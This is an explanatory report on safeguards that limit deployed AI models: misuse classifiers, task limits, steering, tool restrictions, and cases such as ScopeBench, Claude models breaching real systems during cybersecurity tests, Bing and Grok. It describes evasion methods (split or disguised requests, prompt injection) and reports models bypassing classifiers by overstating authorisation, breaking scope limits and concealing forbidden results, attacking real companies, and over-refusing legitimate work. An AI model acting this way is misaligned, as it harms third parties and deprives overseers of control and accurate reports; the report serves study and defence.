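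There is strong evidence that the researchers obtained nothing uniquely dangerous, but it doesn't show whether a more patient attacker could have extended the method. The UK institute's testers had taken a different jailbreak from producing single answers to completing several steps of a task within days, so officials had some reason to want a quick repair. They had much less reason to cut off every foreign user, because nothing in the published findings went beyond what those users could get elsewhere.

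Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to this technique and does not show how well the classifier will block future ones. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic did not say how much more often. In the example above, a rise in the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.7% would divert another 2,000 harmless requests per million.

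The new classifier probably had little direct benefit. Blocked requests now go to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker can still get nearly all of what the Amazon researchers obtained. The classifier may still be useful for closing a route that somebody could have taken further, and it helped get the government's controls lifted.

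A wide margin makes episodes like this more likely, because the more harmless work a developer blocks, the more often someone will get round a block and obtain something harmless. Outsiders may struggle to tell this from a serious failure. Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon and others on a common scale for judging how severe a bypass is. It also narrowed the margin in Fable 5.1, released in September, which lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which software companies usually ship their products, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code.

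### What the classifiers cannot see

A classifier evaluates the text it receives, so an attacker can try to split harmful work into parts that each look harmless. Outside testers did this with Fable 5.1, making requests that Anthropic's rules allow individually and never revealing the overall aim. Most attempts produced nothing that worked. The few that succeeded relied on a second, less capable model for the critical steps, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results alone.

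Anthropic's classifiers assess whole conversations, which makes it harder to split a request into pieces within one. The security firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours attacking safeguards like Fable 5's and found that the safeguards detected the broader pattern once enough pieces had appeared. An attacker can instead spread the pieces over several conversations. To find such attacks, Anthropic keeps all traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It promises not to train models on this data and to log every time a staff member looks at it. Businesses with confidential material are still more exposed than before, and the records don't include what the same person asked a competitor's model.

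Anthropic and OpenAI cannot tell from the text of a request who owns the computer that a user wants to test, so both combine rerouting with access for vetted users.

The method is also poorly suited to a model that fails a behaviour evaluation. The classifiers screen for dangerous requests, but a deceptive or reckless model can do damage in response to an innocent one. Mythos 5 sometimes took destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, according to its system card, and the same model answers most Fable 5 requests. A developer could train a classifier to detect bad conduct in the model's outputs, which is a different task from sorting requests by subject.

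A capable model may work around the filters itself. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model bypassed safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few related incidents made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model appeared to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

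## Keeping a model to one task

A task limit permits a model to do one job and blocks all other requests, whereas a misuse classifier blocks only a few dangerous subjects. For example, a bank that builds a customer assistant on a general model might want it to explain account fees but decline to write poems, debug code or discuss medication. Task limits appeal to a developer whose model has failed a safety evaluation because a short list of permitted jobs is easier to write than a complete list of dangers. The developer could license the model for products like the bank's assistant and keep the open-ended chatbot off the market.

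An answer can be correct and still fall outside the task a model is limited to. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an assistant in clinical research software that should only answer questions about the software. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, even an accurate reply could breach professional norms or regulatory limits.

To keep a hosted model to one task, a company building on it can write instructions for it or put a topic filter in front of it. The company can fine-tune the model to refuse other subjects only if the developer offers fine-tuning. Only the model's operator can use steering, which changes the model's internal activations as it runs.

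### Written instructions

The easiest method is a system prompt that describes the job and tells the model to decline anything else. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human resources helper. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, what it should answer and refuse, a stock refusal, sample replies and rules for resisting users who try to override the instructions.

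The researchers then asked each assistant three sets of questions. The in-scope set had 50 questions, which three people had checked. The plain off-topic set had 3,351 factual questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge. For the disguised set, another language model reworded each off-topic question to resemble the assistant's normal business without changing what was being asked. The researchers asked each open-weight model more than 220,000 questions, including Chinese and Hindi versions.

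Lei and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models and 6 closed ones. The table gives the English results for the closed models and for the largest model from each open-weight family.

| Model | In-scope questions wrongly refused | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
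| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| Mistral (24B) | 26.9% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 0.7% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 1.0% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 4.9% | 83.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 26.3% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

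Disguising off-task questions got them past most of the open-weight models. The 12 models in the main comparison, two from each family, refused an average of 70% of plain off-task questions but only 26% of disguised ones. GPT-4o mini and Mistral resisted disguised questions fairly well, but partly because they refuse many questions of every kind. A bank would soon stop using an assistant that refused a third of its customers' legitimate questions.

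Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 did well on all three sets, so instructions can work on a strong model. But they don't reliably stop a persistent user. Claude Opus 4.1 answered about 5% of the disguised questions. If its failures were independent, a user who sent 20 such questions would have a 62% chance of getting at least one answer. The researchers also used a further disguise, which they did not publish, to get GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer a coding question outside the models' assigned job.

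Once a model has answered one off-topic question, it is also more likely to answer another. The researchers took disguised questions that a model had already answered as the human resources helper, and followed each with a new off-topic question. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 69% to 3% for disguised questions and from nearly 100% to 53% for plain ones. A company can limit this damage by ending the conversation after a breach, but only if it detects the breach.

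Lei and colleagues' results are good evidence about whether a model keeps to its task, but only indirect evidence about whether it can be misused. Developers train models separately to refuse dangerous requests, so a bank assistant that solves an algebra problem might still refuse to help with a weapon. Lei and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has "fundamentally lost control" and may be open to more serious misuse.

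The researchers also tried adding a short instruction after each user message. One version was to forget the message and return to the system prompt before replying, and the other was to restate the question in its simplest form and then respond. The first raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and the model still answered 98% of in-scope questions. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite it raised refusals from 37% to 94%, but the share of in-scope questions answered fell from 97% to 57%. GPT-5 improved modestly with either version, to about 74%. The worst result was for Mistral in Hindi, where the first instruction cut the share of in-scope questions answered from 67% to 19%. A company therefore has to test such a fix on its own model and in its customers' languages. It should also expect users to find disguises that get around the added instruction.

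The newest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025. Nobody appears to have published results on the same test for the leading models of late 2026.

### Topic filters

Because a topic filter is separate from the main model, a user cannot talk the model out of applying it. A simple kind of filter measures how similar a question is to material on the permitted topic. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that first looks up the passages in its railway documents that best match a question. Software converts the question and the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then scores how close they are. If the average score is below 0.3, the assistant rejects the question. A second check, with a threshold of 0.5, applies after the model has written its answer. Because such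 a filter measures whether a question sounds like railway engineering, an off-topic question worded to sound like one about railways could pass.

A company can instead train a small model to recognise which queries are on topic. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, did this at JPMorgan Chase for a chatbot that answers questions about a cash management product. They had 250 real, harmless queries but few off-topic ones, so they used one language model to generate more. A second model tried to distinguish these from real queries, and they used its explanations to improve the next batch. They then trained a one-billion-parameter filter on the real and generated queries and tested it on 200 real queries, of which 46 were off-topic.

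The trained filter was right 76% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.2 working from a written prompt. Both did worse than a filter that let every query through, which would have been right 77% of the time. On macro F1, a fairer measure that gives the allowed and off-topic queries equal weight, the trained filter scored 0.66 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.45, while letting everything through would have scored 0.44. Together, the two measures imply that the trained filter caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly blocked about 24 of the 154 allowed ones, while GPT-5.2 caught only about 2 of the off-topic queries.

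The same training method did far better at detecting attempts to override the instructions. A filter trained this way for another of the bank's products, a search engine for financial reports, recognised such attempts with 95% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.92. The gap suggests that "off-topic" is harder to define than "attack", although the two tests used different products and queries.

Strict filters also reject legitimate questions that happen to contain a suspicious word. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university policy assistant that, after rejecting a question, searches for related permitted material and offers reworded questions the user can click on. This is a practical way to help honest users continue, but it also gives others a hint about which wording the filter accepts.

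### Fine-tuning a model to refuse other subjects

Fine-tuning puts the limit into the model itself. Yunis, Huo and colleagues made an early systematic comparison of methods in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024), using models with up to 8 billion parameters. In ordinary fine-tuning, they gave a model examples of permitted tasks with good answers and of other tasks with the reply "I cannot answer that." In preference training, they showed it a better and a worse reply to each request. They also adapted circuit breaking, the unlearning method that disrupts the model's processing of unwanted material, and trained a probe to sort requests using the model's activations.

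In one experiment, researchers allowed a model to do six kinds of language task, such as summarising articles and judging the tone of reviews. They used maths and program-execution problems as examples of what to refuse. They then tested the model on maths and program execution, and on other kinds of barred request that it had not seen in training, such as recipes.

| Method | Permitted requests wrongly refused | Barred requests refused, familiar kinds | Barred requests refused, unfamiliar kinds |
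|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breaking | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to refuse maths and programming, but it worked less well than the instruction alone on unfamiliar subjects. The last column matters most because a company cannot list every subject its customers might raise. Fine-tuning worked much better when the training examples of barred requests were more varied, and the researchers recommend it when they are. They also found that most methods needed little data, sometimes as few as 128 examples, and that a model could learn to do only a task as narrow as summarising news.

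Circuit breaking worked better on unfamiliar subjects, but its results varied widely with small changes to the training settings. Its refusals were often gibberish that repeated the same few words, so a company would have to detect these and show the customer a proper message instead.

The researchers then attacked the limited models in seven ways, without access to the weights. Circuit breaking and the probe resisted the attacks best, while written instructions and ordinary fine-tuning did poorly. Yunis and colleagues concluded that none of the methods was "even close to perfect". The models are old and small, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. But the weakness on unfamiliar subjects comes from the training examples and could affect a larger model too.

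### Steering

Unlike fine-tuning, steering leaves the model's weights alone. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering to Say No*, applied it to vision-language models, which take a picture and a text as input. They ran each out-of-scope question through the model twice, once by itself and once followed by the start of a refusal, such as "Sorry,". They then averaged over many questions and subtracted:

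refusal direction = average activation with the refusal − average activation without it.

Adding a multiple of this direction to the model's activations pushes it towards refusing. Doing this for every question makes the model refuse nearly everything, including questions it should answer. The researchers therefore trained a small add-on network to adjust the activations for out-of-scope questions and leave those for permitted questions almost unchanged. The training also kept the average adjustments for the two groups at right angles to each other, so that they could not merge into a single adjustment for all questions. In one model, this constraint reduced wrongful refusals of permitted questions from between 80.5% and 100%, depending on the subject, to between 0% and 9.5%.

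Steering made models refuse out-of-scope requests more often than fine-tuning did in 41 of 48 settings. These cover 24 pairings of a model with a permitted subject, each scored once by people and once by another AI model. By the human scores, steering did better in 21 of the 24 pairings. All the cases where it did worse involved one model, InstructBLIP. A written prompt worked very poorly, with refusal rates between 0% and 28.5%.

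A high refusal rate is worth little if the model also refuses permitted questions, so Yang and colleagues combined the two. If *R* is the share of out-of-scope questions refused and *W* the share of in-scope questions wrongly refused, then

score = 2*R*(1 − *W*) / (*R* + 1 − *W*).

For example, with art theory as the permitted subject, fine-tuned InstructBLIP refused 98% of out-of-scope questions and steered InstructBLIP refused 85%. But the fine-tuned version also refused 46.5% of art theory questions, compared with 2.5% for the steered one. Fine-tuning scored 0.69 and steering 0.91. With school geography as the permitted subject, fine-tuning did slightly better on the same model, scoring 0.99 compared with 0.97 for steering.

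The comparison favours steering partly because the training sets were small, with 200 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope examples. Yang and colleagues say fine-tuning becomes unreliable with so few. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the test questions were plain.

Lei and colleagues had tried a simpler form of steering against disguised questions, using three small models and two assistants. Refusal rates rose by 6 to 39 percentage points across all six trials, but the highest was only 74%. Steering is therefore promising for a company that runs its own model and mainly wants to keep honest users on topic, but there is much less evidence that it would stop a determined user.

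### Medicine, where scope has legal weight

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose or treat disease. Some software that supports doctors' decisions is exempt, such as software that offers general information the doctor can check and does not direct a particular treatment. Makers of general chatbots usually state that their products are not for medical advice. The legal status of a medical assistant can therefore depend on whether the model keeps to its intended task.

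*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether instructions could keep a model to one task. The researchers used the May and October 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. They told each model that it was supporting doctors in a clinic, and that because it lacked FDA authorisation it must not give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency. They then asked about preventive care, described an emergency such as a stroke or an opioid overdose, and finally appealed to the model's sympathy. They covered five medical fields and ran each set of requests five times.

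Both models kept to the rules on preventive care, although in 4 of 25 replies Llama-3 began to show device-like advice and then replaced it with an apology, presumably because a separate filter had caught it. In emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice every time and Llama-3 did so 52% of the time, without any trickery. After the appeal to sympathy, the rates were 80% for GPT-4 and 36% for Llama-3.

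The researchers repeated the test with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance added to the instructions. The emergency rates did not change overall. After the appeal, GPT-4's rate was somewhat lower, at 68%, but Llama-3's was 76%, about twice its rate without the examples.

The models broke their instructions, but all the advice they gave was clinically appropriate, so the study is evidence about control of the models, not about harm to patients. Some of the advice, such as giving naloxone for an overdose, is right for any bystander, and someone might die if a model refused to give it. Other advice, such as giving antibiotics through a vein, was suitable only for trained staff.

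Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA will now generally tolerate software that gives doctors a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The National Law Review adds that, under the new guidance, supporting time-critical decisions no longer makes software a device. Some replies that Weissman and colleagues counted as device-like might therefore be acceptable today, but they would still have broken the instructions.

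Many newer models give advice in heavily regulated industries unless told not to. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark, scores a refusal as 1 and full compliance as 0. Many of the 14 models tested scored below 0.10 on this kind of advice, although GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 across the whole benchmark.

Some AI companies now invite users to ask health questions. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is a medical device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms, and that the FDA should intervene. A narrower product can win approval. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that in 2025 an assistant for doctors called Prof Valmed became the first language model product certified in Europe as a moderate-risk medical device. It uses a general OpenAI model to search a curated database of guidelines and published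 research.

### Why a general model resists narrowing

None of these methods reliably removes the model's other abilities. Instructions, filters and steering don't change the weights, and fine-tuning may change the model less than it seems to. Yunis and colleagues compared activations before and after training and found that ordinary fine-tuning and preference training changed them only for the last part of a prompt. They suggest that this leaves "cracks" for attackers, and that circuit breaking is more robust because it changes activations throughout the prompt.

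Someone who gets past a bank assistant's task limit may reach everything the general model can do, so a task limit alone is a poor defence for a model that failed a capability evaluation. If the model failed a behaviour evaluation, the limit only reduces the number of situations in which the model can misbehave.

The permitted job also needs broad abilities. To help with a disputed payment, the assistant has to follow a rambling story, do arithmetic and perhaps translate. It couldn't do the job without those skills, so the company has to state which uses of them it allows.

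People do not word their questions to fit a description of the model's task. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, give the example of a food company whose chatbot may describe products but not give personal medical advice. When a customer with diabetes asks about lunch options, the chatbot should describe the food without giving health advice, so both a full answer and a flat refusal would be wrong. Of 1,000 real cases from working chatbots, 47.6% involved more than one company rule, and those were about three times as likely to go wrong as the others.

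Liu and colleagues then wrote tests for 30 invented companies and ran them on models newer than those in OffTopicEval, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a request involved several rules, error rates across all nine models ranged from 16% for GPT-5.5 to 49% for the weakest. Five of the models were also given matching tests with one rule at a time, and made errors in 2% to 4% of cases. Longer requests were no harder than short ones, so the difficulty seems to come from combining the rules. An AI model graded the responses. The researchers chose combinations likely to cause errors, so ordinary customers would probably see fewer of them, but three real city government chatbots failed 44 of 90 similar tests.

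A company can avoid some of this ambiguity by limiting what the surrounding software can do. An appointment assistant connected only to a calendar cannot move money, whatever a user persuades it to write.

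## Removing tools, permissions and features

A language model produces only text. To send an email or open a web page, it writes a request in a set format, and software outside the model carries the request out. If that software has no email tool, or its machine has no network connection, the request has no effect. Removing the email tool works even if the model has misunderstood its task or an outsider has tricked it, while an instruction not to send email works only if the model follows it.

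Tool limits suit a model that failed a behaviour evaluation, a case where user vetting and misuse classifiers help little. A developer that removes a model's permission to delete files does not have to predict when the model will misbehave. Tool limits do much less about dangerous knowledge, because a model without tools can still explain how to alter a virus.

### What each limit blocks

| Limit | What it blocks | What it leaves |
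|---|---|---|
| Removing a tool | Actions that need that tool, such as sending email | Harmful text, and other tools that can do the same thing |
| Read-only access | Deleting or changing records | Leaks of anything the model can read |
| Human approval for certain actions | Mistaken payments or messages, if the person notices the mistake | Actions that need no approval, and ones that people approve without reading |
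| Session limits | Faults that build up over a long conversation, and long unattended tasks | Harm within a few steps, and users who start again |
| Isolated environment | Contact with outside systems | Damage inside the environment, harmful output that people take out of it, and flaws in the isolation |

One tool can let an agent get around a limit on another. An agent with read-only access to a mailbox cannot delete a message, but if it also has a browser, it can copy the message into a form on a website. It might do this by mistake or because of a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document the model will read. The developer has to work out what the agent can do with all its tools together.

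Broad tools are especially hard to limit. An agent with a browser can transfer money if the user is logged in to a bank, even though nobody set up a payment tool.

### Limits that exist only in writing

Many companies tell an agent what is off limits without blocking its access. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), published in September by researchers at the security firm Dreadnode, measures how often agents then ignore the restriction. It has 30 tasks in which a client has authorised an agent to examine a simulated web application for weaknesses and retrieve a hidden code.

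Each agent did the tasks both with and without a written statement of what was off limits. In one task, the agent had to check whether an ordinary helpdesk account could read a restricted ticket, and the statement prohibited changing any ticket's owner or status. The researchers designed every task so that an agent could get the code only by breaking the stated limits, which meant that any agent that returned the code had broken them. An agent that didn't return it might still have broken them, so another AI model read the full record of its actions and judged whether it had.

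The table gives results for all eight models, with 90 runs each without limits and 180 with them.

| Model | Tasks completed without limits | Runs with proven violations | Runs with proven or judged violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 32.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 67.8% | 23.3% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 18.9% | 45.0% |
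| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 20.0% | 39.4% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 4.4% | 13.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 4.4% | 24.4% |

The number of tasks a model completed was a poor predictor of how often it broke the limits. Opus 4.8 completed more tasks than Sonnet 4.6 but broke the limits less than half as often. The low violation rates for Trinity and Nemotron are less reassuring, because a weak agent may not get far enough in a task to break a limit.

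The last column is probably too high. A specialist checked 100 of the runs in which an agent had returned no code. They found no violation that the AI judge had missed, but agreed with only 36 of the 50 violations it had flagged. After correcting for this, Caldwell and colleagues estimated violation rates ranging from 4.4% for Trinity to 61.9% for Sonnet 4.6.

In 46 runs, the agent obtained the code by a forbidden action but never handed it in. The researchers often saw the agent recognise that it had gone too far, then search for a permitted route until it ran out of turns. A client who saw only the final result would think the agent had simply failed.

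The researchers also tested whether wording matters by writing each statement both as a casual message and as a formal brief with lists of permitted and forbidden actions. On average, the violation rates for the two versions differed by 0.4 percentage points. Opus 4.8 broke the casual version 11 points more often than the formal one, and Qwen broke it 8 points less often, but thirty tasks are too few to establish such differences for a single model. Overall, the results suggest that a company can't rely on formal language to keep an agent within bounds, and Caldwell and colleagues recommend technical containment and monitoring as well.

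Agents would probably break limits less often in ordinary work, where they can usually finish the job by permitted means. The hidden codes also resemble those in hacking contests, so some models may have realised they were being tested, which could have made them more or less careful.

### The test environments that were open to the internet

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. They had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems.

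A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, so Claude had not needed to escape. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, knew that the connection was open.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The models had behaved differently in the four incidents:

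- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In four separate runs it recognised that the company was real but carried on, and it reached a database of live customer or business records.
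- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real. When Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points, the model usually kept going, so the good outcome may have been luck.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September, it thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer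 Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which is still far too often to rely on the models' judgement alone.

Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is convincing because a model without a network connection cannot reach a company's servers, however badly it reasons. The failure was to assume that the isolation existed. The January incident went undetected for about seven months, and the first two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

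A technical limit therefore needs its own test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, before the real runs. It also asks them to confirm that each task is solvable, because an agent that cannot finish by permitted means often looks for others. ScopeBench deliberately creates the same pressure.

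The company also now advises writing a boundary in a prompt as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than a claim, such as "You do not have internet access". The false claim in the original tests may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real. A clear instruction removes that reason for doubt, although the ScopeBench results suggest that some models would still have disobeyed it.

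One check at the start may not be enough. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests, it found other misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to damage outside the test environment. The company has added a classifier that checks for escape attempts or unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But the company's newer monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would not have flagged the PyPI attack, because they accepted Mythos 5's argument that it was in a simulation.

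OpenAI's case shows that even a properly isolated environment can have an unknown flaw. Some tests also need a live internet connection. In a separate incident, reported in August, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Checking for an open connection could not have prevented this, so safeguards in such tests have to catch what the model does with its access.

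### Shorter conversations on Bing

Companies have also withdrawn features from products that millions of people use. In February 2023, Microsoft limited conversations with its new Bing chatbot after users reported odd and disturbing replies, according to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long conversations could confuse the underlying model. The company allowed five turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting one question and its reply as a turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier exchange.

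Users could start another conversation immediately without defeating the limit, because the fault came from a long history, which the new conversation did not have. The limit would have done little to stop a model from giving dangerous answers to single questions.

Microsoft said only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so the cap should have had little effect on most people. Users still objected, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported that the company raised the cap slightly the following week. By 8 March the limits were 10 turns per conversation and 120 per day, according to Digital Trends. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, cited steady engineering progress but gave no figures on how often the chatbot still went wrong.

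### What OpenAI held back from ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, could use a browser, run code in a terminal and read from apps such as Gmail. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists several limits at launch, mostly to guard against prompt injection. OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations so that an attacker could not trick the agent into revealing it. The terminal could download only images and certain datasets, such as official statistics, and the agent could not visit some websites.

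The test results show why OpenAI did not rely on the model's training. In one set of attacks, a web page tried to make the agent fetch sensitive information and pass it on. The agent resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for its predecessor, a version of OpenAI's browsing agent Operator. These figures are for the model alone, without the filters and limits around it, so they are a poor guide to how often an attack on the finished product would succeed. But with memory turned off, even a successful attack could not take anything from the agent's memory.

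On sensitive sites, such as a bank or an email account, software paused OpenAI's agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI also trained the model to ask for the user's approval before making purchases, sending emails and taking similar actions, which works only if the model recognises when to ask. In tests, it asked 91% of the time overall, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and 99.9% to 100% of the time for financial transactions, high-stakes messages and changes to permissions.

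OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers. In testing, the agent refused 89% of these, while the earlier Operator model refused 98%. A bank's software could have enforced the same rule every time by giving the agent a login that can view an account but not move money.

OpenAI had said it might revisit the limits on memory and the terminal. The AI Agent Index's later *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists access to stored memories and past chats but still describes the terminal's network access as limited. OpenAI appears to have lifted the memory restriction and kept the terminal one. It has since withdrawn the product and directs users to a successor, ChatGPT Work.

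### Grok and the apps that were left out

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had much less success in limiting image editing by its chatbot Grok. From late December 2025, users of Musk's social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs. Over 24 hours in early January, the Grok account on X posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, according to a researcher's analysis in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

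xAI's first step was to require a paid subscription. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported on 9 January that this applied on X, while the separate Grok app still made images for free. Even on X the limit had large gaps. It stopped free users only when they made the request in a public reply to Grok, TechSpot found, and they could still edit images through the desktop site or by pressing on a picture in the X app.

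On 14 January, X announced a broader limit. The Washington Times (2026) quotes X's safety team as saying that it had taken measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, and that the rule also covered paying subscribers. X also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts. On 27 and 28 January, it did so for 29 of 43. Many of the prompts stated that the person had not consented. The first round began on the day of the announcement, so a slow rollout might explain some of those results, but the second round took place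 about two weeks later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical prompts.

The limit did have an effect where xAI had applied it. Reuters found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced a flood of such images. But the same editing remained available elsewhere:

- AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found that users could avoid the limits by going to Grok's own website or its image tool, Grok Imagine, according to Desmarais (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*.
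- A reporter at The Verge uploaded pictures of himself, and Grok removed his clothing in the Grok app, in the chatbot on X and on the website. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* notes that the service was free in all three.

A single test could mislead in either direction. When Desmarais tried a prompt on 20 January, Grok refused and returned a message that xAI had blocked such images. A week later, Reuters got them from about two-thirds of its prompts. A retest therefore has to use many prompts and different kinds of subject in every app where people can use the feature.

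xAI could have turned off all editing of uploaded photographs of people until it had a reliable filter. This would have blocked harmless uses, such as removing a stranger from a holiday picture, but it would not have depended on Grok to judge each request. The partial limits did not satisfy regulators. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the images had violated the country's privacy law and that the company's changes did not go far enough, as Karadeglija (2026), in *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, reported. In November, two US state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over the images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

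### The cost of taking tools away

Tools account for much of an agent's value. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) reports that the agent scored 35.3% on a test of spreadsheet work, and 45.5% when it could edit the files directly. OpenAI also advertised that the agent could plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. Without a browser, it could still suggest a menu, but the user would have to do the shopping. OpenAI acknowledged that the additional tools also made the agent riskier overall.

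How much usefulness a model loses depends on which permission the developer removes. An assistant that summarises contracts works just as well if it cannot delete them, but a programming agent that can only read code can do little more than give advice. Requiring users to approve actions preserves more of the model's usefulness but takes up their time, and someone who has approved forty harmless emails may not read the next one carefully.

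Customers can also restore what a developer or an administrator has taken away. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* told business customers that the agent could not use the synced version of Google Drive. The agent could still read the same files if the organisation had enabled another Google Drive connection. An administrator who relied on the first rule would then have been wrong about which files the agent could read.

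Business customers who use a model through an API have even more freedom, because their own software carries out the model's requests. Caldwell and colleagues, for example, supplied the tools for all eight models in their study. If a developer removes web browsing from its chatbot, a customer can write a browsing tool and connect it to the same model. The developer could stop supporting tool requests in the API, but a customer's program could still pick commands out of the model's ordinary text and run them. The developer can forbid API customers to connect certain tools, but it usually cannot stop them from doing so.

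## Usage policies, contracts and open weights

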